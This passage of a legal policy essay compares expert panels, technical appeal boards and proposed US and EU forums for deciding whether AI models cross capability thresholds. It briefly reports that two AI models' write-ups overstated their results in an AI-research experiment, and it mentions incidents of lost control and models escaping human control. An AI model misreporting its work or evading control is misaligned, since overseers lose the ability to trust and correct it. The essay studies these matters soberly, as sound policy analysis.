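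In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the whole treaty "in abeyance". It then asked Lino to suspend the case it had started. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026) reports that he refused because this would let one side decide when proceedings stop and start. India withdrew, and he continued without it.

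Lino has no power to stop construction. In early 2025 Pakistan asked him to make India promise to delay pouring concrete for part of the Ratle dam. He replied that the treaty didn't let him, but warned that India might have to alter finished work if he ruled against it. Pakistan later asked for an early decision on some parts of the design. Lino refused because the parts depend on one another and a rushed decision might miss something. By mid-2026 he was drawing up instructions for modeling specialists, so even an engineer chosen for this subject needed outside help.

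On August 31, 2026 the Court of Arbitration ruled that the treaty was still in force. It barred India from raising parts of the Ratle dam above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which he expects to give in July 2027. India called the ruling a "so-called award" from an illegal body. Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, quotes analysts who think the ruling gives Pakistan a moral advantage but no way to enforce it.

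By July 2027, almost 11 years will have passed since India asked for an expert. Most of the delay was over who should decide, not over dam design. Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration* recommends that any treaty with both a technical expert and a court settle in advance which goes first and how far each binds the other. An AI statute should do the same, because a developer and a government that disagree about a model will each call the dispute "technical" or "legal" depending on where they expect to win.

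### Why the losing side should accept the answer

Expertise alone does not give anyone authority over other people, so defenders of binding panels need another source for the panels' authority. Pamuk objects that Kantrowitz's design for a science court was elitist, and in her own version the scientists argue before a jury of ordinary citizens.

Consent is the most obvious reason the findings could bind. DuPont and the residents' lawyers each accepted the risk of losing before anyone knew the results. The residents' consent was imperfect because most took no part in the negotiations, although they could have opted out. India also consented in 1960, but it is hard to hold a government to its word when it changes its mind 65 years later. DuPont could not walk away because American courts enforced the settlement. An AI developer would be in DuPont's position, but the government might be closer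 to India's, so a statute would have to bind officials as firmly as the company.

Joint selection matters because few people can check the scientists' work. The residents' lawyers could hardly dismiss the C8 epidemiologists as DuPont's scientists after helping to choose them. In AI, where most experts have ties to developers or the government, each side could strike names from a list that disclosed those ties.

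Giving a panel a narrow question, written before the evidence comes in, keeps its scientists from using their authority to decide other matters. If the panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can check whether it answered only that question. The C8 panel published its studies in scientific journals, where other epidemiologists could criticize them. An AI panel could not publish secret test questions, but it could explain its method and how it weighed the results.

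In the C8 case, the people who had drunk the water were parties to the settlement, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model would not be parties to any agreement between its developer and the government. A developer and an administration that both wanted to release a model could choose agreeable scientists, consent to be bound by their findings, and meet every formal condition. Congress could guard against this by giving an independent public office a say in choosing the panel.

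*Arthrex* is another obstacle because it limits when scientists inside the executive branch can make final decisions. A panel created by a lawsuit settlement or an agreement to arbitrate a particular dispute would probably be legally safer than a permanent panel with power over every developer.

### Whether a capability threshold is a question for a panel

Whether a panel like the C8 panel could decide if a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on how fully the threshold is defined, including the standard of proof. Suppose a panel studies a model and concludes that there is a 30% chance it can do the work of a competent AI research engineer. Under the C8 panel's "more likely than not" standard, the model has not crossed the threshold. Under the standard for food additives, the developer would have to show with reasonable certainty that the model can't do this work, and would lose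 on the same finding.

Choosing between those standards means judging how much risk is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *M* the harm from missing a dangerous model, and *W* the harm from wrongly restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model does less expected harm than leaving it alone when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%, as it was for C8. If missing a dangerous model is nine times worse, the cutoff falls to 10%, and a model with a 30% chance of having the capability is well above it.

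Scientists can estimate *p*. They may help to estimate the damage a dangerous model would do, but *M* and *W* depend on how people value safety, competition and access to useful tools. If a statute covers any model that "can automate AI research" without setting a cutoff, the panel will have to pick one itself, perhaps without noticing.

Deciding whether a model "can" do something also requires other judgments. If a model completes only some of the research tasks in a test, the panel could estimate how much faster research would go if people did the rest. But it could not say how much faster is too fast, just as scientists could not have chosen the baseline in the Fable 5 dispute.

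A binding panel would be better suited to a narrower question, such as whether a model with a stated computing budget and stated tools is more than 10% likely to match a named group of engineers on at least 70% of a sealed set of two-week tasks. The panel could answer that and explain how it reached its answer. But the narrower the question, the further it gets from the actual danger and the sooner it goes out of date. A model might fail the sealed tasks and still speed up research in a way that nobody had thought to test. Congress could have officials rewrite the question every few months through a public process, as long as they did not change it during a case.

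Slowness would be harder to fix. The C8 panel took more than six years and Lafitte took 21 months, while the Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days. An AI panel would need its members, security clearances and computing power in place before a dispute began. Someone would also need the power to decide whether the model stays on sale during the tests, and Lino had no comparable power at Ratle.

The findings should probably also expire. C8 is the same chemical it was in 2012, but people keep finding ways to make existing AI models do more. If a finding that a model lacked some capability bound the government forever, as the C8 panel's findings bound the residents near Parkersburg, officials could do nothing when someone later showed that the model had it.

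## Boards that combine lawyers and technical members

Most threshold disputes require both interpreting a statute and judging technical tests, so a panel of only lawyers or only scientists would have to decide questions outside its expertise. On a *mixed board*, lawyers hear the case together with scientists or engineers, who are called *technically qualified members* and have the same vote as the lawyers.

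In an ordinary trial, expert witnesses give their technical opinions in the courtroom, the other side's lawyers challenge them, and the judge decides whom to believe. A technically qualified board member can ask follow-up questions that a lawyer wouldn't think of, then explain the answers to the other members. But the member gives that explanation in private after the hearing, so the developer isn't there to object if the member is wrong about how a benchmark works.

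### The Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal

Companies that make or import chemicals in the European Union must register them with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). If the agency still has concerns about a chemical, it can order more tests, which may be expensive and use animals. A company that objects can go to the agency's Board of Appeal.

The Board has three members. According to reachonline.eu's *Article 89*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, draws up a list of candidates after a public call, and the agency's Management Board appoints members from it. At least one member must be a lawyer, and at least one must have a relevant degree and long experience in assessing chemical risks. Fasey and Bolzonello (2019) described a board of two lawyers and one technical member, who was then Fasey himself.

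Members serve five years, renewable once, and may not take instructions or do other work for the agency. Only the Commission can remove them early, and only on serious grounds, under reachonline.eu's *TITLE-X*. A member with a personal interest in a case must step aside. Members must also declare competing interests, which a chairperson assesses under ECHA's *Prevention and Management of potential Conflicts of Interest* (2024).

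An appeal automatically suspends ECHA's decision, so a company ordered to run a test can wait for the outcome of the appeal. If the Board finds an error, it can send the case back or use any of ECHA's powers, including making a new decision. When it sends a case back, ECHA must follow the Board's reasoning unless the circumstances change.

Around 2018, nine people worked in the Board's registry, according to ECHA. Five were lawyers, and four directly supported the Board's work on appeals. Companies and EU governments can challenge the Board's decisions in the EU courts, and two challenges from 2017 tested how closely the Board may review the agency's science.

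### Germany v ECHA

One of the two cases concerned benpat, a stabilizer that slows the aging of tires and other rubber products. Germany's chemicals authority evaluated it for the EU and suspected that it persists in the environment. A committee of experts from the member states agreed unanimously on further tests, and the agency ordered them in October 2015.

The companies had to measure how fast benpat breaks down in surface water and identify the substances it turns into. If the results were inconclusive, they had to run a second test in sediment. Two of the companies appealed.

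The Board noticed that benpat might not dissolve well enough for the water test. No more than 45 micrograms dissolve in a liter of water, but the international guidelines for the test suggested that identifying the main breakdown products could take more than 100 micrograms per liter, and sometimes more than 1,000. Neither the agency nor the companies could name a method that would work at the lower concentration. In September 2017 the Board kept the water test but required the companies only to make reasonable efforts to identify the products. It canceled the sediment test because benpat can bind to sediment in a form that laboratories can't extract, and the agency had not shown a realistic chance of useful results.

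Germany challenged the Board's decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. It argued that the Board should check only procedure, since the member states' experts had already agreed on the science. Failing that, Germany argued, the Board should step in only for a *manifest* (obvious) *error*. EU courts use this standard when they review highly complex scientific findings.

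In *Germany v ECHA* (2019), the General Court rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that legislators had given the Board scientific members so that it could assess complex technical facts for itself. The Board must therefore examine whether the company's arguments show any error, obvious or not.

The two sides thus faced very different standards on the same chemistry. The companies had to show the Board that the agency was wrong, while Germany had to show the court that the Board was *obviously* wrong, which in practice left the final decision on the science to the Board. Germany couldn't meet that standard. It said that detection methods had improved since 2004 and that its scientists assumed the test would work at about half the usual concentration, but it gave no details to support either claim.

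A second judgment on the same day limited what the Board must review. The chemical company BASF Grenzach had lost an appeal about triclosan, an antibacterial, and complained that the Board should have evaluated the substance again from scratch. According to ECHA's *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions*, the court held that the Board need not do so and should mainly confine itself to the appellant's arguments. This is narrower than de novo review, but much closer to it than the deferential review American courts apply to agencies. The Board may therefore miss an error that nobody raises.

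Germany's best objection was to the Board's membership. Germany pointed out that two lawyers could outvote the only scientist and so replace the judgment of a committee of experts with a lay opinion. It also doubted that one person could work through the thousands of pages in a scientific study.

The court answered the workload objection well, noting that the Board looks only for the errors a company alleges and that the agency can appoint extra members. Its answer on competence was weaker. It relied on the qualifications the rules require and noted that Germany had not explained what expertise these members lacked, but neither point shows that the lawyers understood the chemistry. They hardly needed to for the water test, which only required seeing that 45 is less than 100. The sediment test was harder, and the two lawyers may have trusted their colleague on it.

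Germany also complained about delay. The appeal took more than 20 months, and the deadline for the test results moved from April 2018 to March 2020. The court replied that legislators had chosen automatic suspension deliberately, partly to spare companies and animals from tests that the agency had no right to demand. *Advancing REACH* (2021), a report for the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), later set out options for faster appeals, discretionary suspension and narrower review.

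Automatically suspending an order during an appeal is reasonable when the order requires more testing. If the order takes a dangerous AI model off the market, suspension would put the model back on sale for the whole appeal. An AI statute could suspend testing orders automatically and leave withdrawal orders in force unless the board decides otherwise.

The Board also decides plain questions of law. In May 2026 it annulled a demand that the company LANXESS test a chemical for effects on the developing nervous system. According to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal*, the agency had relied on a provision that did not clearly authorize such a test, a legal problem that a toxicologist's expertise would have done little to resolve.

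### Changes to the Board in 2026

The agency's Management Board has decided that the three members will no longer be permanent staff. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1782 de la Comisión* (2026) adapted the rules to this change in July. Temporary membership could make it easier to recruit working scientists, but people with other jobs are more likely to have conflicts of interest.

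Under the new rules, the agency's executive director considers the chair's views and then appoints a registrar to manage the appeals. The registrar can set and extend deadlines, including the agency's deadline for its defense, but a party can take a refused or disputed extension to the chair. According to the draft in Europalov's *Det europeiske kjemikaliebyrås klageinstans* (2026), the registrar answers to the chair on appeals and to an agency director on staff matters.

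The registrar has no vote, so this is much milder than the US patent director's power to keep cases from his judges. Still, the registrar manages the timetable of every appeal while employed by one of the parties. An AI board could avoid this problem by having its own budget and hiring its own staff.

### The nuclear licensing boards

American nuclear regulation has an older model with the proportions reversed. In 1962 Congress authorized three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, with one member experienced in running hearings and two with technical or other suitable qualifications. In practice, a lawyer has usually presided alongside two scientists or engineers, who could outvote the lawyer.

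The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints the pool from which each board's members are drawn. The commission's staff review the safety of a proposed plant and appear at the hearing as a party, but the board doesn't have to accept their view. If a party thinks a board member is biased, it asks that member to withdraw. If the member refuses, the commission decides.

One of these boards had to apply a numerical threshold. A group of utilities called Private Fuel Storage wanted to keep used reactor fuel in casks in Skull Valley, Utah, near a route that F-16 fighters took to a training range. The facility had to be able to withstand a crash unless the chance of one was below about one in a million per year. In March 2003 the board found the chance was more than four in a million.

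The company then argued that most crashes would not break a cask open. The board held hearings in private for security reasons and ruled in February 2005 that the chance of a crash releasing radiation was below one in a million. The vote was 2–1, and the dissenter, Peter Lam, was a nuclear engineer. The commission later granted a license, but nobody built the facility.

The result depended on whether the threshold applied to crashes or to releases of radiation, a choice much like that of the baseline in the Fable 5 dispute. Engineers could estimate either number, but deciding which one mattered meant deciding what the rule was for. Lam's dissent also showed publicly that two qualified people had looked at the same evidence and disagreed.

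The commissioners, whom the Senate confirms, can overturn a board, which helps to satisfy *Arthrex*. They can also halt a case without overturning the board. In 2010 a board refused to let the Energy Department withdraw its application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commissioners split evenly on whether to overturn that ruling, then told the board to wrap up its work because money was running out. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to resume the licensing process.

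### Part-time technical judges at the Unified Patent Court

The Unified Patent Court draws its technical judges from a pool, so a dispute over a drug can go to a chemist and one over a phone to an electronics engineer. A three-member technical board can't cover every field as easily. The technical judges need a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, as well as knowledge of patent litigation, and a committee of the member states appoints them.

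Recruiting these judges can create conflicts of interest. Klos (2022) reported in *Patent attorney dominance among UPC technical judges leads to conflict debate* that 43 of the first 51 selected were patent attorneys from private firms or companies. In Kluwer IP Law's *'Unfortunate' that rules for judges Unified Patent Court came so late*, the patent litigator Christof Augenstein explained that few European countries had technical judges to recruit, and that most of the court's part-time judges would keep their other jobs because it would pay them by the hour. A judge might therefore hear a case while also advising a competitor of one of the litigants.

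The Unified Patent Court (2023) adopted a code of conduct shortly before it opened. The code bars part-time technical judges from representing clients before the court or advising on its pending cases. Judges must look for possible conflicts and disclose them. These include work by the judge's firm for or against a party in the past three years, and regular work for a party's competitor. The president of the trial or appeals court then decides whether the judge may sit. If the president allows it, the parties learn of the possible conflict and can object.

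These rules can leave a case short of eligible judges. JD Supra's *UPC Insights New Technical Judges* reports that the court later added 21 technical judges, mainly from national courts and patent offices, who can sit when judges from private practice or industry have conflicts.

An AI board could copy the disclosure rules, but it would have trouble finding enough independent technical members. Europe has many patent examiners who have never worked for a litigant. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they all compete, so a rule against recent work for a party or its competitors would exclude nearly everyone who has lately worked at one. The board would depend on academics, government testers and people who left the industry some years ago, whose knowledge may be out of date.

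### Testing a member's private knowledge

Parties can challenge some of the technical knowledge that members bring to a case. The European Commission's new rules for the chemicals board allow it to consider only documents that both sides have seen and had a chance to comment on. The Unified Patent Court's treaty similarly limits decisions to facts and evidence the parties could comment on. American nuclear boards may rely on a technical fact from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own expertise, but they must identify it on the record and let the parties dispute it.

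Such rules work best when a member relies on a definite fact. Suppose a member of an AI board believes that a certain software tool usually raises a model's score by ten points. The board can put that to both sides, and the developer's engineers can reply that this model already had the tool. The rules help much less with a general sense that a result looks too good or that the testers gave up too early. That kind of judgment is a large part of the reason to have an expert on the board, and the expert may not notice using it.

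The chemicals board's secrecy rules make this harder. They cover the votes and members' opinions on the scientific and technical side of a case. Secrecy lets members change their minds and protects them from pressure. But a chemist could tell two lawyers in private that laboratories manage such tests all the time, and the parties would not hear it. Nobody outside the board would know if the lawyers then outvoted the chemist.

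An AI board could send both sides a short draft of its technical assumptions a few days before deciding, and it could publish dissents, as the nuclear boards do. These steps would not reveal everything a member thinks, but they would probably catch the most damaging kind of mistake, a confident but false statement about the technology that the developer or the government could easily have corrected.

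### How the EU AI Act designates a model

Europe's AI Act of 2024 also sets something close to a capability threshold. It places extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly those that are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The developers must test these models for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

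The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects these arguments as too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

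The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, based on evidence such as benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users. The developer can request a reassessment after six months, but only for detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the request fails, it must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that believes the Commission misread the original benchmarks has no new reason, so its remedy is to sue.

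### The scientific panel

Scientists give advice before the decision is made. On June 1, 2026, the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise national authorities and its AI Office, which enforces these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel has at least one expert from each EU country and no more than three from any country, and that at least 80% must come from the EU and its close partners.

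The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, updated on November 5, lists members including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing group Apollo Research; and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Most of the members are academics. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

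Panel members may not work for a model developer or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule does not bar past employment, which seems unavoidable if the panel is to include people who have worked on frontier models.

The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel can't designate a model as having systemic risk, and the Commission can do so without an alert. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, and on the prospect of AI that improves itself.

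### Appeals go to generalist judges

No expert board hears appeals against a designation. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency like the European Chemicals Agency, and the Act doesn't give it an appeal board. A developer has two months to sue in the General Court, whose judges are lawyers who hear cases on subjects from trademarks to sanctions. The developer can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The same is true if the Commission orders a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

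Under the reasoning in *Germany v ECHA*, such an AI developer would probably get the limited review that Germany got from the General Court, rather than the fuller review that the benpat companies got from the chemicals board. The board could look for any error because it had a scientist among its members. The General Court has no scientist members, and when the facts are highly complex it looks only for manifest errors or abuse of power. In a November 2025 judgment on Lexploria, it still allowed the chemicals agency "broad discretion" over complex scientific assessments.

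In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the same court held that EU institutions may depart from their scientific committee's opinion only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. If judges applied this rule to the AI panel, the Commission would find it hard to ignore clear advice from its own experts. A designation that the panel supported would also be harder to challenge, even if the panel was wrong.

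The nearest precedent comes from another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which also uses numerical thresholds to create a presumption that a company can try to rebut. In September 2023, the Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a "gatekeeper" with special duties. ByteDance sued that November, and the General Court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The court ruled under a fast procedure in July 2024, finding some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning but upholding the designation. Eight months is quick for a court, though several new models may come out in that time.

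No developer appears to have challenged an AI designation in court so far, which is unsurprising because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other matters, such as delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and would not have created an appeal board.

The European system has one advantage over the American one. Any EU government can challenge a Commission decision without showing that it has suffered harm, so a country that thought the Commission had wrongly accepted a developer's arguments could sue. Research groups and members of the public would find it much harder to bring a case.

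If the EU later wanted a mixed board for these appeals, it could have trouble finding members. Many of the best candidates are already on the panel that advises on designations, and nobody who advised on a designation should also judge the appeal.

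## Forums proposed for AI disputes, tested on one case

Congress has not created a forum for disputes over AI capabilities, but people have proposed several. Most plans let officials restrict a model quickly and leave any review to an ordinary court. Few let technical experts decide an appeal.

### What Congress has drafted

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

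The transparency and audit sections of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, provide no appeal for developers. Developers would also have little to appeal, because large developers would set their own risk thresholds and licensed private auditors would judge whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. Expert panels would advise the government only on which auditors to license.

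In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework so far but finds it unclear what happens when an auditor judges a developer's safeguards inadequate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the government could sue a developer over other failures, such as not hiring an auditor, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The developer could then defend itself in court.

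In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and it does include an appeal.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information relied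 on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The hearing rules don't cover cases where some of that information is classified.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. To keep the model restricted after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding. Once the final order was issued, the developer could ask the federal trial court in Washington to decide whether it was arbitrary or capricious. Before then, courts could hear only constitutional challenges.

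This would be a large improvement on the June shutdown, because the developer would get reasons, evidence, deadlines and a statement of what would end the restriction. Federal officials, including the president, could also restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, so another export control letter on that ground would be unenforceable.

But the Secretary would be judging an appeal against his own order. He could delegate the hearing to an officer of his choice, who would not need any technical training. A provisional order could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June shutdown. If the Secretary let it expire, the developer would have lost sales for all that time and no judge would have examined the evidence.

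The bill would not cover every capability threshold either. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a catastrophic risk must involve a model helping with certain weapons or cyberattacks, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A finding that a model can automate AI research would not be enough unless officials connected it to one of these.

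### Making the government go to court

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would put the burden of going to court on the government. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

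Under this rule, the Lutnick letter of Friday, June 12 would have lapsed the following Monday unless government lawyers had gone to a judge. A developer that chose to negotiate rather than sue, as Anthropic did, would still get a court's review. Officials would also know from the start that they had three days to prepare their evidence, which might discourage them from acting on a weak report.

The judge would still be a generalist ruling quickly on a frightening technical claim, and many judges would probably extend the order to be safe. ARI's default outside emergencies is much stricter. If a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release stops until someone resolves the dispute, and the plan sets no deadline for doing so.

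In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a security review agency built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. He argues that Congress must create a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings, because either one alone would fail. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. For an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary fix. An independent party would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written determination within 30 days or the order would lapse. The government would carry the burden of proof, and courts could review the result.

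The agency could match its remedy to the problem. It might require only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, but restrict access to a model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards.

Rasser expects the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours. He replies that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the review before release. This reply is good for a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, which testers could rerun in hours, but weak for a claim that a model can automate AI research, because a single research task may take weeks.

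He also argues that a new agency could hardly be more open to capture than the current system, in which the outcome may depend on which chief executive can phone which cabinet secretary. He would add fixed terms for the agency's leaders, cooling-off rules, and funding from Congress instead of from industry. These safeguards would help, but the same agency would test the model, order the restriction and write the determination, so the developer would not reach a neutral decision-maker until it got to court.

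### Judge Braswell's tribunal

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, would separate the judges from the regulator. She argues in *Law at the speed of innovation* that AI is developing faster than courts and legislatures can respond, and that generalist judges with crowded dockets can't study every new technology that comes before them. A specialized tribunal could decide actual disputes as they arose, and she thinks this would produce narrower rules than a statute written to anticipate everything. Its members would learn how AI systems work and fail, so they could ask better questions and recognize when they needed an expert.

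She suggests three forms for the tribunal. One is modeled on the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes between the Labor Department and employers accused of running unsafe workplaces. The commission is independent of the department, whereas the Patent Trial and Appeal Board answers to the official whose agency granted the patents. But for more than two years from April 2023, the commission had too few members to decide appeals. An AI tribunal whose members needed Senate confirmation could have the same problem.

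The tribunal could instead hear private disputes when both sides agree. This might suit a customer and a developer arguing over a contract. It would be less useful to a developer whose model the government has restricted, since officials who expect to lose can refuse to take part.

In her third version, an ordinary court sends a technical question to the tribunal and is free to reject the answer. Congress could probably set this up fairly easily, because the tribunal's members would not make final decisions, so *Arthrex* should not be an obstacle. If the answer came in writing, both sides could criticize it, which they can't do when an adviser teaches a judge in private. A standing body would also be ready when a case began, so the judge would not have to spend months finding an expert.

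This version has two weaknesses. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally can't consider new evidence, so the tribunal could explain why a test was flawed but couldn't run a better one unless Congress allowed it. And a judge who doesn't understand the question may adopt the tribunal's answer, making it binding in practice. Dominguez Braswell presents all three versions as ideas to explore. The third seems the easiest to try.

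### An industry body and a treaty body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. An AI body built on this model could pay high salaries without waiting for Congress, and its staff would know the technology.

A hearing officer and, normally, two people with industry experience decide a FINRA disciplinary case. The loser can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and outside members, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and finally to a federal appeals court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the Commission had reviewed the expulsion, because a private body probably can't make such a decision without government oversight. An AI version of FINRA would need a similar government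 check before it took a developer's models off the market.

Industry panelists work tolerably well in the brokerage industry because it has thousands of firms, most of which have no stake in any one case. On an AI panel, an industry member would usually come from a direct competitor. ARI rejects a "self-regulating guild" and would let only the government impose penalties.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty relies mostly on limits on computing power. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An international expert group, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor approved runs and could pause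 any that showed worrying capabilities.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the experts, and either country could veto their decisions. A developer that thought a pause was unjustified could therefore ask its own government to veto it. This process is closer to diplomacy than to an appeal, and two developers with the same evidence might get different results. But Scher and colleagues were trying to design an agreement that two governments that distrust each other might sign, and those governments would probably have rejected a tribunal that could overrule them.

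One part of the treaty would be useful in a national law because it lets experts act quickly without making permanent policy alone. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

### Finding people to judge the tests

Each of these forums needs people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They also quote David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI lab, as saying in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget needed to develop a frontier model. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser, and has received about $30 million since 2024.

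The estimates of 5,000 and 150 cover people who build models. Judging a test requires somewhat different skills, so academics, government testers and people at independent evaluation groups could do much of the judging. Some of them have conflicts of interest too. A professor may consult for a developer, and an evaluation group may depend on developers for income or early access to models. Many former employees of developers still own shares.

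The most obvious rule bars anyone who works for a developer from judging a case. A tribunal could hardly do without this rule, even though it excludes all 5,000 researchers in the estimate. Setting a cooling-off period for former employees is harder. After two years away, someone may be fairly free of old loyalties but will have missed several generations of models. A one-year period, with a longer ban on cases involving the former employer, would give the tribunal judges with more current knowledge.

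Shares need a stricter rule. A federal judge who owns even one share in a party must step aside from the case. An AI tribunal would have to extend this rule to shares in the party's competitors, because a member with shares in one developer might profit from restricting another's model. Members could sell their shares, and federal officials who sell to remove a conflict can often postpone the tax. But shares in a private company may be hard to sell, so the rule would exclude some of the people with the most recent experience.

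Paying outside test labs raises a similar problem. Bullock warns that if developers hire and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of a lab's revenue that can come from one developer, and rotate the labs. The cap could exclude a small, excellent lab with one large client, and each rotation would require new testers to learn the developer's systems.

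Limits on what members can do after they leave may have the biggest drawback of any rule, because they make recruiting harder. The Great American AI Act draft would let the Commerce Department pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Leading developers can offer far more. Someone who has to accept that pay and then stay out of the industry for years may not apply.

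A tribunal could avoid part of this problem by letting people with conflicts of interest testify but not vote. A developer's engineer may know better than anyone why a test failed. As a witness, the engineer has to explain the failure openly, and the other side can challenge the explanation. The voting members would need enough training to follow the argument, but they would not have to be among the 150.

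### What evidence of research automation could look like

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an experiment that resembles a test a regulator might use. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model's score was the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. If the human method improved a result by 10 points and the model's method improved it by 1.5, the model would score 15%.

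GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

On this evidence, neither of the first two models was close to inventing such methods on its own. But the evidence comes from a single task with a limited budget, so it can't show that they would fail at other kinds of research. The newer models' scores are harder to interpret, because those models might be better at research or might have memorized part of the answer.

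Suppose Congress places duties on any model that can "invent training methods comparable to those of human researchers". The regulator turns this into a test using ten recent human methods. A model crosses the threshold if it achieves, on average, at least half the gain from the human methods. A model from a hypothetical developer, Tern, averages 55%, so the regulator restricts it.

Tern searches the model's training data and finds papers describing four of the ten methods. The model averaged 85% on those four and 35% on the other six. Tern says the test was unsound. The regulator replies that human researchers read papers too, and that the 35% is probably too low because its testers gave the model a small budget.

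The two sides disagree about the legal question of whether a model can "invent" a method it has read about. They may also disagree about the factual question of which papers were in the training data. The hardest question is whether a larger budget would have raised the score on the other six tasks from 35% to more than 50%.

### Tern's appeal in six forums

An *ordinary court* would work from the regulator's file. If Tern had raised the four papers before the decision and the regulator had ignored them, the judges would probably cancel the finding. If the regulator had answered with a reasonable paragraph about the small budget, the judges would probably defer to that answer. They would not find out what the model can do in either case. But they would decide the meaning of "invent" for themselves, and that could settle the case. If the word excludes methods the model has read about, only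 six scores count, and their average is well below the line.

A *single-subject court* would review the same file with the same deference, unless Congress gave it a different standard of review. It would hear so few cases that its judges would have little chance to learn the value of asking early in a case what material a model had processed. Their interpretation of "invent" would apply to every developer, with no rival court to question it.

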